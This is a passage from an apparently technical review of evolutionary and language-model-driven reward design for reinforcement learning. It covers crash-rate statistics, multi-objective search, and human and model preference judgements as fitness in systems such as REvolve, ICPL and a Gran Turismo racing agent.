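A search may be unable to take crashes into account even when everyone agrees that a crash is far worse than a slow trip. Suppose one candidate reward trains a car that crashes once in 1,000 runs and another trains a car that crashes once in 10,000. If the search scores each on 100 rollouts, there is a 90% chance that neither car crashes and the two look equally safe. If the more dangerous car is slightly faster, its reward then wins. This is worse than noise because drivers can often gain speed by taking risks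 that seldom go wrong, so the search would keep selecting for that speed while the crashes hardly ever appeared in the score.

The usual rule of thumb is that if a policy has no crashes in $n$ independent runs, its crash rate could still be as high as

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the ordinary 95% level of confidence. A perfect result in 100 of Han and colleagues' scenarios would therefore be compatible with a crash in 3% of them. To show that a car goes at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes, a designer would need about 1.5 million kilometres without one, for each candidate.

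Raising the penalty doesn't help. If a metric gives 1 point per kilometre and the required standard is 500,000 kilometres per crash, the rule above sets the crash penalty at 500,000 points. One crash in 100 trips of 10 kilometres then lowers the average score by 5,000 points, while perfect progress adds only 10. Any candidate with a single unlucky run is eliminated, and the rest are ranked on speed.

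A designer can instead count events that are more common than crashes and usually precede them. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over, and these reports can be used to calculate miles per disengagement. But Knox and colleagues point out that a safety driver who takes over sooner can lower miles per disengagement while raising miles per collision. A search that used miles per disengagement as its metric would favour driving that makes safety drivers slower to take over.

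Another remedy is to test every candidate on difficult scenarios, such as a child running out between parked cars, so that crashes are common enough to count. However, the average then depends on the mix of scenarios, so choosing the mix introduces another set of weights. It is probably better to require every candidate to pass these scenarios than to average them with ordinary trips.

### Surroundings that respond to the agent

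In the reward design problem, the transition function is fixed, so every candidate reward function faces the same environment. When the environment includes other people or agents who adapt, it changes. For example, a driver who cuts into small gaps gets ahead as long as others brake. If most drivers did the same, fewer would brake and the habit would no longer help.

Many simulations leave out how people react to a robot. Zhao and colleagues tested their robot among simulated people who avoid each other but do not react to the robot. When these people kept the same goals throughout, the searched reward shortened the robot's average path from 22.5 to 20.0 and cut collisions from 4.9% to 4.0%, but the share of time the robot spent where people were about to walk rose from 3.1% to 8.9%. Real people would slow down, step aside or complain, whereas the robot's shortcuts had no effect on how the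 simulated crowd moved.

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens when all the agents evolve. For agent $i$, the chance of each next state depends on the policies of all the others, written $\pi^{-i}$:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \pi^{-i})$$

When the other agents learn, the same behaviour leads to different results, so its fitness changes. A reward function that was best in one generation may not be best in the next, and Abrantes and colleagues conclude that reward evolution has no clear point to settle at. This makes old scores unreliable in a search. A reward function that scored 0.8 against the first generation may be worse than a new one that scores 0.7 against much tougher opponents. The designer has to score both again against the same opponents, and even then the result holds only for those opponents.

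Abrantes and colleagues avoid searching for a reward function by using a fixed one that encourages each agent to survive and to help its relatives survive. This works in their simulations because they define success as the survival and spread of an agent's genes, but a car designer has no such definition of success.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, go further and remove the fitness score altogether. Their agents move about a two-dimensional arena and eat. Each agent has an energy level, which rises by 1 with every meal and falls a little with each time step and each movement. Low energy and old age raise an agent's chance of dying, and high energy raises its chance of having a child. The child inherits the parent's reward function with small random changes and learns its own policy from scratch:

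$$r = w_{\text{food}} \times \text{meals} + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}} \times \text{effort}$$

Nobody scores the two weights. Reward functions spread if the agents that carry them leave more descendants.

After 300 to 400 generations, the weight on food was positive in nearly all agents in all five runs, and mostly above 4. The weight on effort was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two, so movement was rewarding in itself. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the positive weight helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, although it wastes energy once they have learned to forage.

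The reward weights depended heavily on conditions in the arena. When food was easy to find, the food weight rarely grew large and the effort weight showed no clear trend, presumably because agents could survive with almost any reward function. When the food kept moving to a different corner, the effort weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

A designer who selects by survival therefore still has to choose a metric. Kanagawa and Doya had to set the energy used by movement, the energy gained from a meal and the odds of birth and death, and these settings act as weights. When movement used 50% more energy, half of the populations died out, and when it used twice as much, all of them did. Survival also doesn't rank the candidates that remain. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes such a rule as a threshold that a candidate either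 meets or fails. That suits the study of how animals' rewards evolved, but a company that needs one car has to choose among the survivors by some other means.

### Keeping the goals apart

If nobody can agree on the weights, the search can leave them out and return several candidates. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. For example, C would dominate a policy with scores of 0.75 and 0.60. None of A, B and C dominates another, so a multi-objective search keeps all three. The set of undominated results is called the *Pareto front*.

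NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm of this kind, fits into the outer loop as a different rule for selection. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) sets out the steps:

1. Put the current parents and their offspring into one group of $2N$ candidates.
2. Place the undominated ones in the first layer. Set them aside, place the undominated ones among the rest in the second layer, and continue in this way.
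3. Fill the next generation of $N$ from the first layer downwards.
4. Make new offspring by mutation and crossover, with better odds for parents from higher layers.
5. At the end, return the undominated candidates.

A search can also score the set as a whole by its *hypervolume*, which for two goals is the area of the graph that the set dominates. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* defines a candidate's contribution as the change in hypervolume from adding it to the set. Measured from zero on both goals, the area for A and B together is 0.660. Adding C raises it to 0.682, so C is worth keeping even though no weighted sum would choose it.

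The method works best with two or three goals. Suppose 16 candidates are scored on nine goals, and the scores on different goals are independent. The chance that a given rival beats a candidate on all nine is 1 in 512, so on average more than 15 of the 16 are undominated and selection can rule out almost none of them. Real goals overlap, which reduces the problem, but noise makes it worse because a single lucky score can keep a poor candidate.

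With few goals and many points, by contrast, only a small share of the points is undominated. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, scored moments of recorded self-driving for safety, efficiency and interaction with others, and found that only 0.23% were undominated. They take this as a sign of how rarely a car does well on everything. But about 0.5% of 10,000 points with three random scores would be undominated too, so a small share is normal.

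Some methods rank the goals instead of weighting them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues that weighted driving rewards can put comfort or efficiency ahead of safety, and trains agents with an order of priority among the goals. A strict order makes sense for safety, but between progress and comfort it never picks a compromise, because the lower goal only breaks ties. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) uses a softer version, in which the less important goal counts in only some of the comparisons between candidates. Someone must still choose how often it counts, and that frequency acts as a weight.

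### Reward searches that return more than one answer

Most of the reward searches described so far keep several candidates while they run but return only one. *R2E*, for example, outputs only the top reward function in its pool. Searches that keep the goals separate to the end seem rare.

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the lack of a single metric. A language model writes one reward component for each of the user's numerical requirements, then proposes five sets of weights. In a simulated task that balances service against energy use, two of the five starting sets produced undominated results. The search then adjusts the weights until a policy meets every requirement. When Xie and colleagues made the energy weight 500 times too large, the search took 5.2 rounds on average. The user chooses the trade-off in advance by setting the requirements, and the search doesn't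 show how a slightly different requirement would have affected the other objectives.

*MOCHA* (2026) returns a set of trade-offs. It searches over designs together with the weights in each design's control objective. It keeps those weights separate from the weights used to evaluate the result, because a controller that optimises for 60% progress and 40% comfort may be the best one for a person who values them at 70% and 30%. Reward and metric are distinct in the same way. But the search varies only designs and weights, so it can't write a new reward term.

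*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a different kind of variety. It evolves rewards together with the information the agent observes, and stores the results in a grid called a MAP-Elites archive. One axis is the number of values the agent observes and the other is the length of the reward code. The best candidate in each cell survives, even if candidates in other cells score higher. This prevents the search from refining only one idea, but a long program and a short one may train cars that are equally uncomfortable to ride in. A designer who wants a choice of trade-offs could use progress and comfort as the axes instead.

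*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses no task metric. Its population consists of pairs of a reward function and the policy trained on it. The search scores every policy on every reward function. A pair survives if its policy gets the highest score on its own reward function and does better there than random behaviour. The search then uses one language-model prompt to identify missing kinds of behaviour from the whole table of scores, and another to write reward functions that fill the gaps.

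Whether this rule keeps C's trade-off depends on the reward C learned from. If C had learned from a weighted sum of progress and comfort, A or B would score higher on that sum and the rule would drop C's pair. If C had learned from a reward that counts progress only on rides with a comfort score of at least 0.6, C would score highest on that reward and the rule would keep its pair. So the method can keep a policy that no weighted sum selects, if someone or something writes the reward that favours it.

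Bolouri and colleagues tried the method on a card-handling task and three simulated bodies. A two-legged "cheetah" learned to gallop backwards, crawl and jump on the spot. By their measure, the final populations were 1.8 times as varied as those from the same search without the planning prompt. That comparison is shaky because they measured each search's variety with that search's own reward functions.

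A fairer test used ten card tasks that the search had not seen. A controller learned to switch between 15 of the stored policies. In 62% of comparisons, it did better after 10,000 episodes than a policy trained from scratch did after 20,000. The figure was 53% with policies from the search without planning. There were only three runs of each. The episode counts also leave out the work of building the collection, so the saving depends on how many new tasks arrive.

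Bolouri and colleagues recommend ordinary training when the objective is known, and a varied collection of behaviours when people can't yet say what they will need. Driving fits neither case well, because people already know a good deal about what they want from a car, and a collection that includes driving backwards at speed would not help them.

### Choosing from the set

A designer who ends up with A, B and C can at least see the trade-off at each step. Moving from B to C raises progress by 0.10 and lowers comfort by 0.18, and moving from C to A raises progress by another 0.15 and lowers comfort by another 0.22. People may find it easier to accept or refuse a trade-off like this than to choose a weight before anyone has trained a car.

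*MOAE* (2026), which searches over the behaviour of AI agents rather than reward functions, separates these two jobs. Its archive keeps the trade-offs, and a separate rule, which can include constraints, determines what to use. For the three cars, the rule might be to pick the fastest one with a comfort score of at least 0.6. A company could change the minimum comfort score for a city with rougher roads and pick another car from the archive without a new search.

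The rule needs the same checks as a metric would. Knox and colleagues note that a multi-objective method often still needs a way to combine the goals before anyone can use its policies, and that their tests apply to that choice too. A rule that ranks a crash above a parked car is just as unsafe when it is applied after the search. Someone must also still set the limit of 0.6, and it is probably better to let passengers try rides on either side of it than to ask them for a number.

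## Using people's judgements as fitness

Passengers who can't put a number on comfort can still say which of two rides they preferred. Hazra and colleagues use such choices in *REvolve*, where people watch pairs of recorded drives and their preferences replace the task metric in every round of selection.

### From choices to ratings

A judge watches two video clips of 30 to 40 seconds, each from a different trained policy, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Hazra and colleagues ask for comparisons instead of scores because a judge's scoring standards would change over time. A drive that looks good in the first round, when most cars crash, may look poor by the last round.

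Selection still needs a number for each candidate, so the search converts the choices into Elo ratings. Every candidate starts at 1500. When candidates $A$ and $B$ have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

and after the comparison its rating becomes

$$\sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + K\,(f - E_A), \qquad K = 32$$

where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. If both candidates stand at 1500, each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains $32 \times (1 - 0.5) = 16$ points and moves to 1516, while the loser drops to 1484. If the loser then wins a rematch, it gains 17.5 points, because the ratings gave it only a 45% chance. It finishes at 1501.5 and the other at 1498.5, so the order of the results affects the ratings slightly even when each side has won once.

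Ten evaluators each judge 20 pairs per round, which makes 200 comparisons a round and 1,400 over a seven-round search. Some pairs match a new candidate with an old one, and the search updates all the ratings after each round.

Judges also tick boxes for the aspects of the driving that were satisfactory or needed work. A template turns the ticks into text, and the language model receives this text when it revises the reward function. In one example, the judges approved of the car's speed, lane keeping, turns and avoidance of collisions, but not its steering. The model then changed the smoothness term from the first of these forms to the second:

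$$e^{-T s/0.1} \quad\longrightarrow\quad e^{-T (s/0.1)^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of recent steering actions and $T$ is a constant. With $T = 1$, erratic steering with $s = 0.2$ now earns 0.02 instead of 0.14, but mild wobbling with $s = 0.05$ earns 0.78 instead of 0.61. If the judges had objected to mild wobbling, the edit made the problem worse. A tick identifies the fault but not how bad it was or when it happened.

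### How the final agents rated

Fresh evaluators, who had not taken part in the search, compared the best agents from each method:

| Agent | Driving | Running humanoid | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| *REvolve*, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| *REvolve*, automated version | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| *Eureka*, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| *Eureka*, automated version | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
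| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The Elo formula converts the rating gaps into expected win rates, counting a tie as half a win. In driving, the agent from *REvolve* with human feedback has an expected win rate of 57% against its automated counterpart, 61% against *Eureka*'s human-feedback agent and 74% against the expert's. The human driver's expected win rate against it is only 52%.

These rates assume that the ratings had settled. An agent that won its first six comparisons against opponents rated 1500 would already be rated 1586, so a few one-sided results could produce the same ratings as many close ones.

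Hazra and colleagues ran each search with two random seeds and give no margins of error for the ratings, so small gaps in the table mean little. The overall pattern is more convincing, because human feedback improved both search methods on all three tasks, by 46 to 123 points.

Hazra and colleagues plotted progress using the hand-built metrics described earlier, because Elo ratings from separate searches aren't comparable. Agents from the human-guided searches scored higher on these metrics too. The best driving reward reached 0.84, against 0.81 for the automated version, and the best humanoid ran at an average of 5.67, against 4.71. Since the metrics weren't used to select the human-guided agents, these scores are an independent check that choosing by eye did not lower measured performance.

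The curves can't show whether people noticed anything the metric misses, so the only evidence on that is the ratings from fresh judges. Oddly, the search that selected for speed found a slower humanoid than the one that didn't. Sparse feedback or bad luck probably limited the automated search. If so, part of the advantage of human feedback comes from comparing it with a weak baseline.

The driving task also had a goal that people could state. The language model's prompt specified a speed of 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second, smooth driving and keeping to the centre of the road. The metric uses the same speed range, widened by one metre per second at each end. The judges were therefore choosing among rewards that the model had written from a prompt that already covered much of the metric.

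Later benchmarks haven't retested the use of human judgements as fitness in *REvolve*. Gao and colleagues ran only its automated version, and *R2E* also compared its methods on task metrics.

### Comments alone and choices alone

The human-feedback version of *REvolve* replaces the automated version's metric with people's ratings and adds their comments to the prompts. Two smaller experiments help separate the effects of these two changes.

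Ma and colleagues' trial with *Eureka* used comments without any ranking. The language model wrote one reward function per round, and a team member described in everyday language what was wrong with the resulting humanoid. An early version moved in a "duck walk" with its torso low, so the model added rewards for height and an upright posture. The next version hopped on one foot. The model added a penalty for uneven use of the legs but dropped its earlier penalty for a low torso. The team member noticed this by reading the code, which not every judge could do, and asked for the penalty back.

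The trial needed only five reward functions, and it produced the slower, steadier humanoid that most of the 20 viewers preferred to the metric-driven one. All 20 judged the same two agents, so although their votes are good evidence that these two differ, they only weakly support the claim that written comments would usually produce a better agent.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, tested choices without comments. The language model writes six reward functions per round for five rounds. A person picks the best and the worst video in each round, and the model receives both reward functions, along with records of how their components changed during training. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four. With four more to choose the overall winner from the five rounds, the total is

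$$5 \times (5 + 4) + 4 = 49$$

Yu and colleagues first simulated a perfect judge by using the task metric to pick the best and worst candidates. The results were about as good as *Eureka*'s with the same number of candidates, even though *Eureka* also gave the model the metric's values.

Real volunteers did somewhat worse because speed is hard to judge from a video. In one round, the six humanoids scored between 0.2 and 5.9. The volunteer correctly rejected the slow ones but chose the one that scored 4.5 over the one that scored 5.9, because the two ran in different directions. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a four-legged robot follows random commands, since viewers could not tell whether it was obeying.

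People were more useful on a task without a metric, making a humanoid "jump like a real human". Most early candidates lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. A metric for height would have favoured them, but candidates of this kind improved little in later rounds. The volunteer chose one that tried to jump with both legs and never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Of 20 new volunteers, 17 preferred the resulting agent to the best one from a search without feedback. Like the comparison with *Eureka*, this was a vote on one pair of agents, but the choice in the first round shows that a person can select a failed attempt because it looks promising, which a metric rarely allows.

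Newer systems are designed to use even fewer judgements. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model proposes rewards for movements that express happiness, sadness, fear or anger in a four-legged robot, and people's preferences are used to refine those rewards. As few as four queries produced the desired behaviour. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues go further by having a model rank the Gran Turismo agents, so that a person only has to comment on the best one.

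### What the judgements cost

Watching 1,400 pairs of 35-second clips one after the other takes about 27 hours, far less than the 5,600 GPU-hours the driving search used. A designer with the resources for the training can therefore usually collect more judgements.

Scheduling the judges is harder because each round of driving takes about 50 hours to train, and nobody can judge it until training finishes. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, volunteers waited several hours between rounds, and each search lasted two to three days.

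In the first round, 200 comparisons give each of 16 candidates 25 appearances. If all 16 were equally good, chance would still spread their ratings with a standard deviation of about 50 points, and the luckiest would finish near 1590. More comparisons would hardly reduce this spread, because with $K$ fixed at 32 the ratings always depend mostly on the latest few dozen results. It is better to fit all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the whole set of recorded choices most likely, because the error then shrinks as judgements accumulate.

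### What the ratings leave out

Elo ratings only measure candidates relative to each other. Each comparison moves points from one candidate to another, so the average stays at 1500 however good the candidates become. A car rated 1600 may still drive dangerously if the cars it was compared with are also dangerous. Hazra and colleagues let the search stop when a candidate matches human driving, but that requires the judges to compare candidates' clips with a human driver's. Including the same few reference drives in every round would give the ratings a fixed point and show whether the candidates are still improving.

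A search can also use the comparisons directly to select candidates. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) lists evolutionary methods that avoid a single fitness number, including one that uses dueling bandits, which are algorithms for deciding which pair to compare next. This removes the rating scale, but each comparison still shows only which candidate is better.

People judging short clips can easily miss rare events such as crashes. A candidate that appears in 25 comparisons gets less than 15 minutes of viewing. If its car crashes once an hour, there is a 78% chance that the judges never see a crash, even if every clip is different. The near-tie with the human driver therefore may not mean that the agent drives as safely. In the heavier-traffic test described earlier, the human finished every run, while the agent with the best *REvolve* reward fell far short of finishing.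 A designer should count crashes automatically over many long runs, reject candidates that exceed a limit, and show people only the rest. Viewers also can't feel sharp braking, so peak acceleration is worth measuring separately.

Ten judges are a small sample of the people a car affects. If 60% of the public prefers car A to car B, about one in six panels of ten would still have a majority for B, and showing the same ten people more clips would not correct this. The volunteers may also differ from the public. For example, Yu and colleagues recruited on a campus, and all their participants were students aged 19 to 30.

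The way a study presents the clips can also influence the judges. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed its five volunteers each clip's total reward as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy. But judges who can see a score may follow it whenever the choice is hard, so a search that uses judgements in place of a metric should hide scores from the judges.

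A single rating also hides disagreement. If six judges always prefer A and four always prefer B, A's rating should settle about 70 points above B's. The gap would be the same if all ten judges were nearly indifferent and each chose A 60% of the time. In the first case, the search will produce a car that four in ten people reject every time.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds a separate reward model for each person through a guided conversation, which avoids averaging. Its two studies covered people's ideas of respectful behaviour and their decisions in moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car. An evolutionary search could treat the ratings for passengers, cyclists and other groups as separate goals, but each group would then need enough judges of its own.

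### Training a reward model instead

The more common way to learn from preferences is to train a reward model, usually a neural network that estimates how much people would like a piece of behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes two steps. The first fits the model to a set of comparisons, with the same calculation that *R\** uses to fit the weights of its reward functions. This calculation uses the same curve as the Elo formula, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 rating points. The second step uses the fitted model as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike an Elo rating, which applies only to one trained policy, a reward model can score behaviour that nobody has judged, so a single policy can train on its scores while people continue to label new clips.

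Hazra and colleagues argue that a reward model needs far more data, citing a video model that learned from 650,000 clips. But that model was trained to recognise human actions, and a reward model for driving could read speed and lane position directly. Yu and colleagues give better evidence, citing more than 10,000 labelled comparisons for learning to press a button. By contrast, *CRED* (2026) asked people for only six comparisons per task, and the rewards inferred from their answers ran on physical robots that had to avoid asphalt roads or electronics on a table. Those tasks probably involved only a few preferences.

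Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches using simulated judges. PEBBLE, the strongest of their three reward-model methods on most of these tasks, received 15,000 comparisons, and *ICPL* received 49. Each figure is the best of five attempts.

| Task | PEBBLE | 30 drafts without feedback | *ICPL*, simulated judge | *ICPL*, real volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running ant | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
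| Running humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Turning an object (Shadow hand) | 0.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Turning an object (Allegro hand) | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |

The best of 30 first drafts, shown in the third column, beat PEBBLE on all four tasks without any preferences guiding the drafts. Most of the reduction in the number of preferences needed therefore comes from what the language model already knew about physical tasks and from access to the environment's code, neither of which PEBBLE had. Preferences from real volunteers clearly improved results on the ant, helped less on the Shadow hand and made almost no difference on the other two tasks.

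Using a reward model can shorten training. *ICPL* took 16.4 hours because it trained 30 policies, while a reward-model method with the same learning algorithm took about two hours. PEBBLE, which also learns a reward model, uses a slower algorithm and took about as long as *ICPL*. The difference matters most when each policy takes a lot of compute to train. If a driving policy with a learned reward took ten times as long to train as one candidate in the search, it would need 500 GPU-hours, compared with 5,600 for the whole search. Collecting 10,000 comparisons of driving clips would add about 170 hours of viewing.

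*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how PEBBLE, a reward-model method, recalculates the rewards for its stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so old rollouts remain useful. Other such methods collect judgements on the pairs about which the model is least confident. A search with Elo ratings could similarly use most of its comparisons on candidates close to the survival threshold.

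The main advantage of *REvolve* is that its reward is a program people can read. Its best driving reward assigns −100 to a collision and −10 to driving too slowly, but the last step limits the total to between −1 and 1, so both penalties become −1. A collision also ends the run, so the agent loses later rewards. The speed term alone can reach about 1.8, and whenever it exceeds 1, smoother steering adds nothing. A designer can find and correct these faults in a few minutes, whereas similar faults in a neural network would be much harder to locate. But someone has to read the program to find them, and the judges saw only videos.

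A search can also combine the two approaches. *CoRe* (2026) has a language model refine the reward code and uses preference labels to guide the search. In a search like *REvolve*, a designer could use the 200 comparisons from each round twice, first to rank the candidates and then to fit the weights inside their reward functions. This would keep the code readable and might let the search train fewer policies.

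## Using a model's judgements as fitness

A search guided by people has to pause after every round while they watch the clips. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can compare the same clips as soon as training ends. The designer only has to state the request in words, and the model's interpretation of it replaces the metric.

### A race with good sportsmanship

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues built a search of this kind at Sony AI for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and kept the request vague on purpose. Each search has four rounds:

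1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. It gets a commented list of the variables that describe the cars and the track, but not the game's code.
2. A filter keeps the five reward functions that best match the judgements collected so far.
3. The inner loop trains an agent on each of the five for 300 epochs of 6,000 steps. After the first round, the agents also learn from the stored experience of the previous round's best agent.
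4. GPT-4.1 compares the five agents in pairs, which takes ten comparisons.
5. A Bradley–Terry model turns the ten choices into a ranking.
6. A person watches the best agent and comments on its driving. GPT-4o receives the comments in the next round, along with that agent's reward function and a record of its training.

At the end, new agents train on the winning reward for 1,500 epochs without any borrowed experience.

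For each comparison, GPT-4.1 gets up to three minutes of driving from both agents, cut into 15-second clips, together with the game's data for every frame. It describes and compares the two agents clip by clip. A language model then reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent, with no option of a tie. The recordings last 10 to 30 minutes, so most of each race does not affect the choice.

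The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent a strength. It uses the same curve as the Elo formula but fits all the results at once, so the sequence of matches doesn't matter. When every agent meets every other exactly once, as here, ranking by strength gives the same order as counting wins.

### Results over ten searches

The baseline was GT Sophy, an agent that has outraced top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward over a long period. In the final test, an agent started last in 100 four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Ma and colleagues measured how long it touched other cars and how long it spent off the track, and counted it as finishing last if either time exceeded the limit.

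They ran ten searches with the full system and ten with each of two reduced versions. The first reduced version followed Text2Reward, an earlier system in which the language model writes one reward per round and a person comments on the resulting agent. The second kept the filter and the judge but replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
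|---|---|---|---|
| Final agents within the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Final agents that outplaced GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

For comparison, GT Sophy's average distance was 318 metres, and that of an expert human player was 549.

The table gives stronger evidence that the person's comments helped than that the model's judgements did. Ma and colleagues point out that if GPT-4.1 had picked agents at random, the full system would have been equivalent to writing one reward per round, so the gap between the first two columns estimates what the judge and the filter added. In ten searches, gaps of 10 against 8 and 3 against 1 could easily be luck, but a gap as large as 10 against 3 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

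Without human comments, the reward functions tended to get worse from round to round, and the final agents mostly failed on contact or track limits. This may be partly because the prompt told the language model to summarise the agent's behaviour without saying whether any of it was good or bad, while a person could write that the agent was hitting people. All the human comments came from one author, an expert in the game and the method, so a casual player's comments might help less.

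The final test also has weaknesses. Ma and colleagues set the conduct limits at the longest contact time and longest time off the track among five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy passes by definition, which they acknowledge favours it. They also ranked the 100 races by performance and kept only the middle half, which probably excluded some of the races with the worst crashes. Contact time doesn't distinguish a driver who rams another from the one who is hit.

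This test is a finishing place with two limits, so a designer could have used it as the fitness score. The experiment shows that the search can do well on a measure it never used, but the only evidence on sportsmanship beyond contact and track limits is the comparison with people's preferences, described below. Ma and colleagues also ran one search for each of two requests that nobody had tried in the game with reinforcement learning, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched the results judged that both agents did as requested.

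### How often the model agreed with people

Ma and colleagues randomly sampled ten rounds from their searches, which gave 100 pairs of agents. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs from video, and every pair had at least two judges.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video and game data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using game data only | 71.5% |
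| GPT-4.1 with people, using video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Suppose that every pair has a better agent and that each person picks it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.785$$

which gives $q \approx 0.88$. By the same reasoning, the model picks the better agent about 82% of the time, so it makes about half as many errors again as a person does. With video alone it would be right about 67% of the time. People used nothing but video, so the model made up for weaker eyesight with the game's data. A designer whose simulator records less should expect a weaker judge, although models released since GPT-4.1 may read video better.

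Comparing each pair more than once can reduce errors. *Gran Turismo*'s judge compared one recording of each agent, so a lucky start could decide the choice. *R2S-Eval* (2026) also uses a vision-language model and a Bradley–Terry fit, but to rank robot policies. It samples many pairs of videos, and both policies in each pair have the same task and starting position.

### Why the filter needed about 100 judgements

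The filter in step 2 is there to avoid training on poor reward functions. Each stored judgement records two stretches of driving and which one the judge preferred. A candidate reward function $R$ can score both stretches without any training. It matches the judgement if it gives the preferred stretch the higher average reward per step. If it matches $P$ out of $n$ judgements, its *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

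$$\sigma(R) = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

The coefficient is 1 when the candidate matches every judgement, −1 when it matches none, and about 0 when it orders the stretches at random. A candidate that matches eight out of ten scores 0.6.

A worthless candidate can score well on a few judgements by chance. It matches at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time, but it almost never matches 70 out of 100. The search adds ten judgements per round, so the filter had none in the first round and only 30 in the last. Ten judgements about the same five agents also carry less information than ten about different agents.

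Ma and colleagues checked this by pooling the 400 judgements from their ten searches. They calculated $\sigma$ from subsets of different sizes and tested whether the reward function with the higher $\sigma$ had trained the agent that the judge preferred. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when $\sigma$ was calculated from around 100 judgements or more. Even this result may be optimistic, because the test set included the judgements used to calculate $\sigma$. They conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results. It could still help a designer who reuses judgements from earlier searches, since it takes almost no computing time.

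### Letting the model write the metric

A model can also write a formula once and let the formula do the judging. Cardenoso and Caarls do this with LEARN-Opt, the system presented in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. The user describes the robot and the task in ordinary language and supplies neither a metric nor the simulator's code. The search then works as follows:

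1. A language model writes eight reward functions, and the inner loop trains an agent on each.
2. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a metric, and writes one program that computes it from recorded runs and another that ranks the candidates.
3. It repeats step 2 until there are three such pairs of programs, called analysers.
4. Each analyser names its best candidate, and the majority wins.
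5. The model writes eight variations of the winner, and the same three analysers judge them. This happens five times.

Cardenoso and Caarls compared the system with *Eureka*, which used metrics written by people, and with the simulator's default rewards. They used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and ran each search ten times per task. They then retrained agents on each final reward with four new seeds and scored them with the human-written metrics:

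| Task and human metric | Default reward | *Eureka*, average (best) | LEARN-Opt, average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.8 | 5.0 (4.5) | 5.6 (3.4) |
| Quadcopter, distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.39) |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.0 | 5.6 (7.8) | 5.3 (8.1) |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.8 | 4.0 (5.9) | 4.5 (5.4) |
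| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.52) |

On every task, the average search with either method produced a worse reward than the default. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten searches beat the default on four tasks, so Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running several searches. But they identified the best search using the human-written metric, on the same seeds they report. A designer without a metric would have to choose among the ten final agents some other way, or accept an average one.

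Another experiment gave LEARN-Opt the human-written metrics and changed nothing else. The ant's average speed rose from 5.3 to 7.0, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.5 to 0.4. The quadcopter improved similarly, the humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and the pole got worse. The model's own metrics therefore made some searches worse, even on a task as simple as running forwards. None of the five tasks resembles sportsmanship, because a person can write the metric for each in one line.

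Cardenoso and Caarls also tested the voting. They took 150 sets of trained candidates and checked whether the analysers chose the candidate that scored best on the human metric. Adding analysers improved the choice up to about three, but giving each analyser more metrics made it worse. If three analysers each found the best candidate 70% of the time and erred independently, at least two would find it 78% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because one model wrote all three, as with the critics in *R\**.

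### Checking rollouts against the instruction

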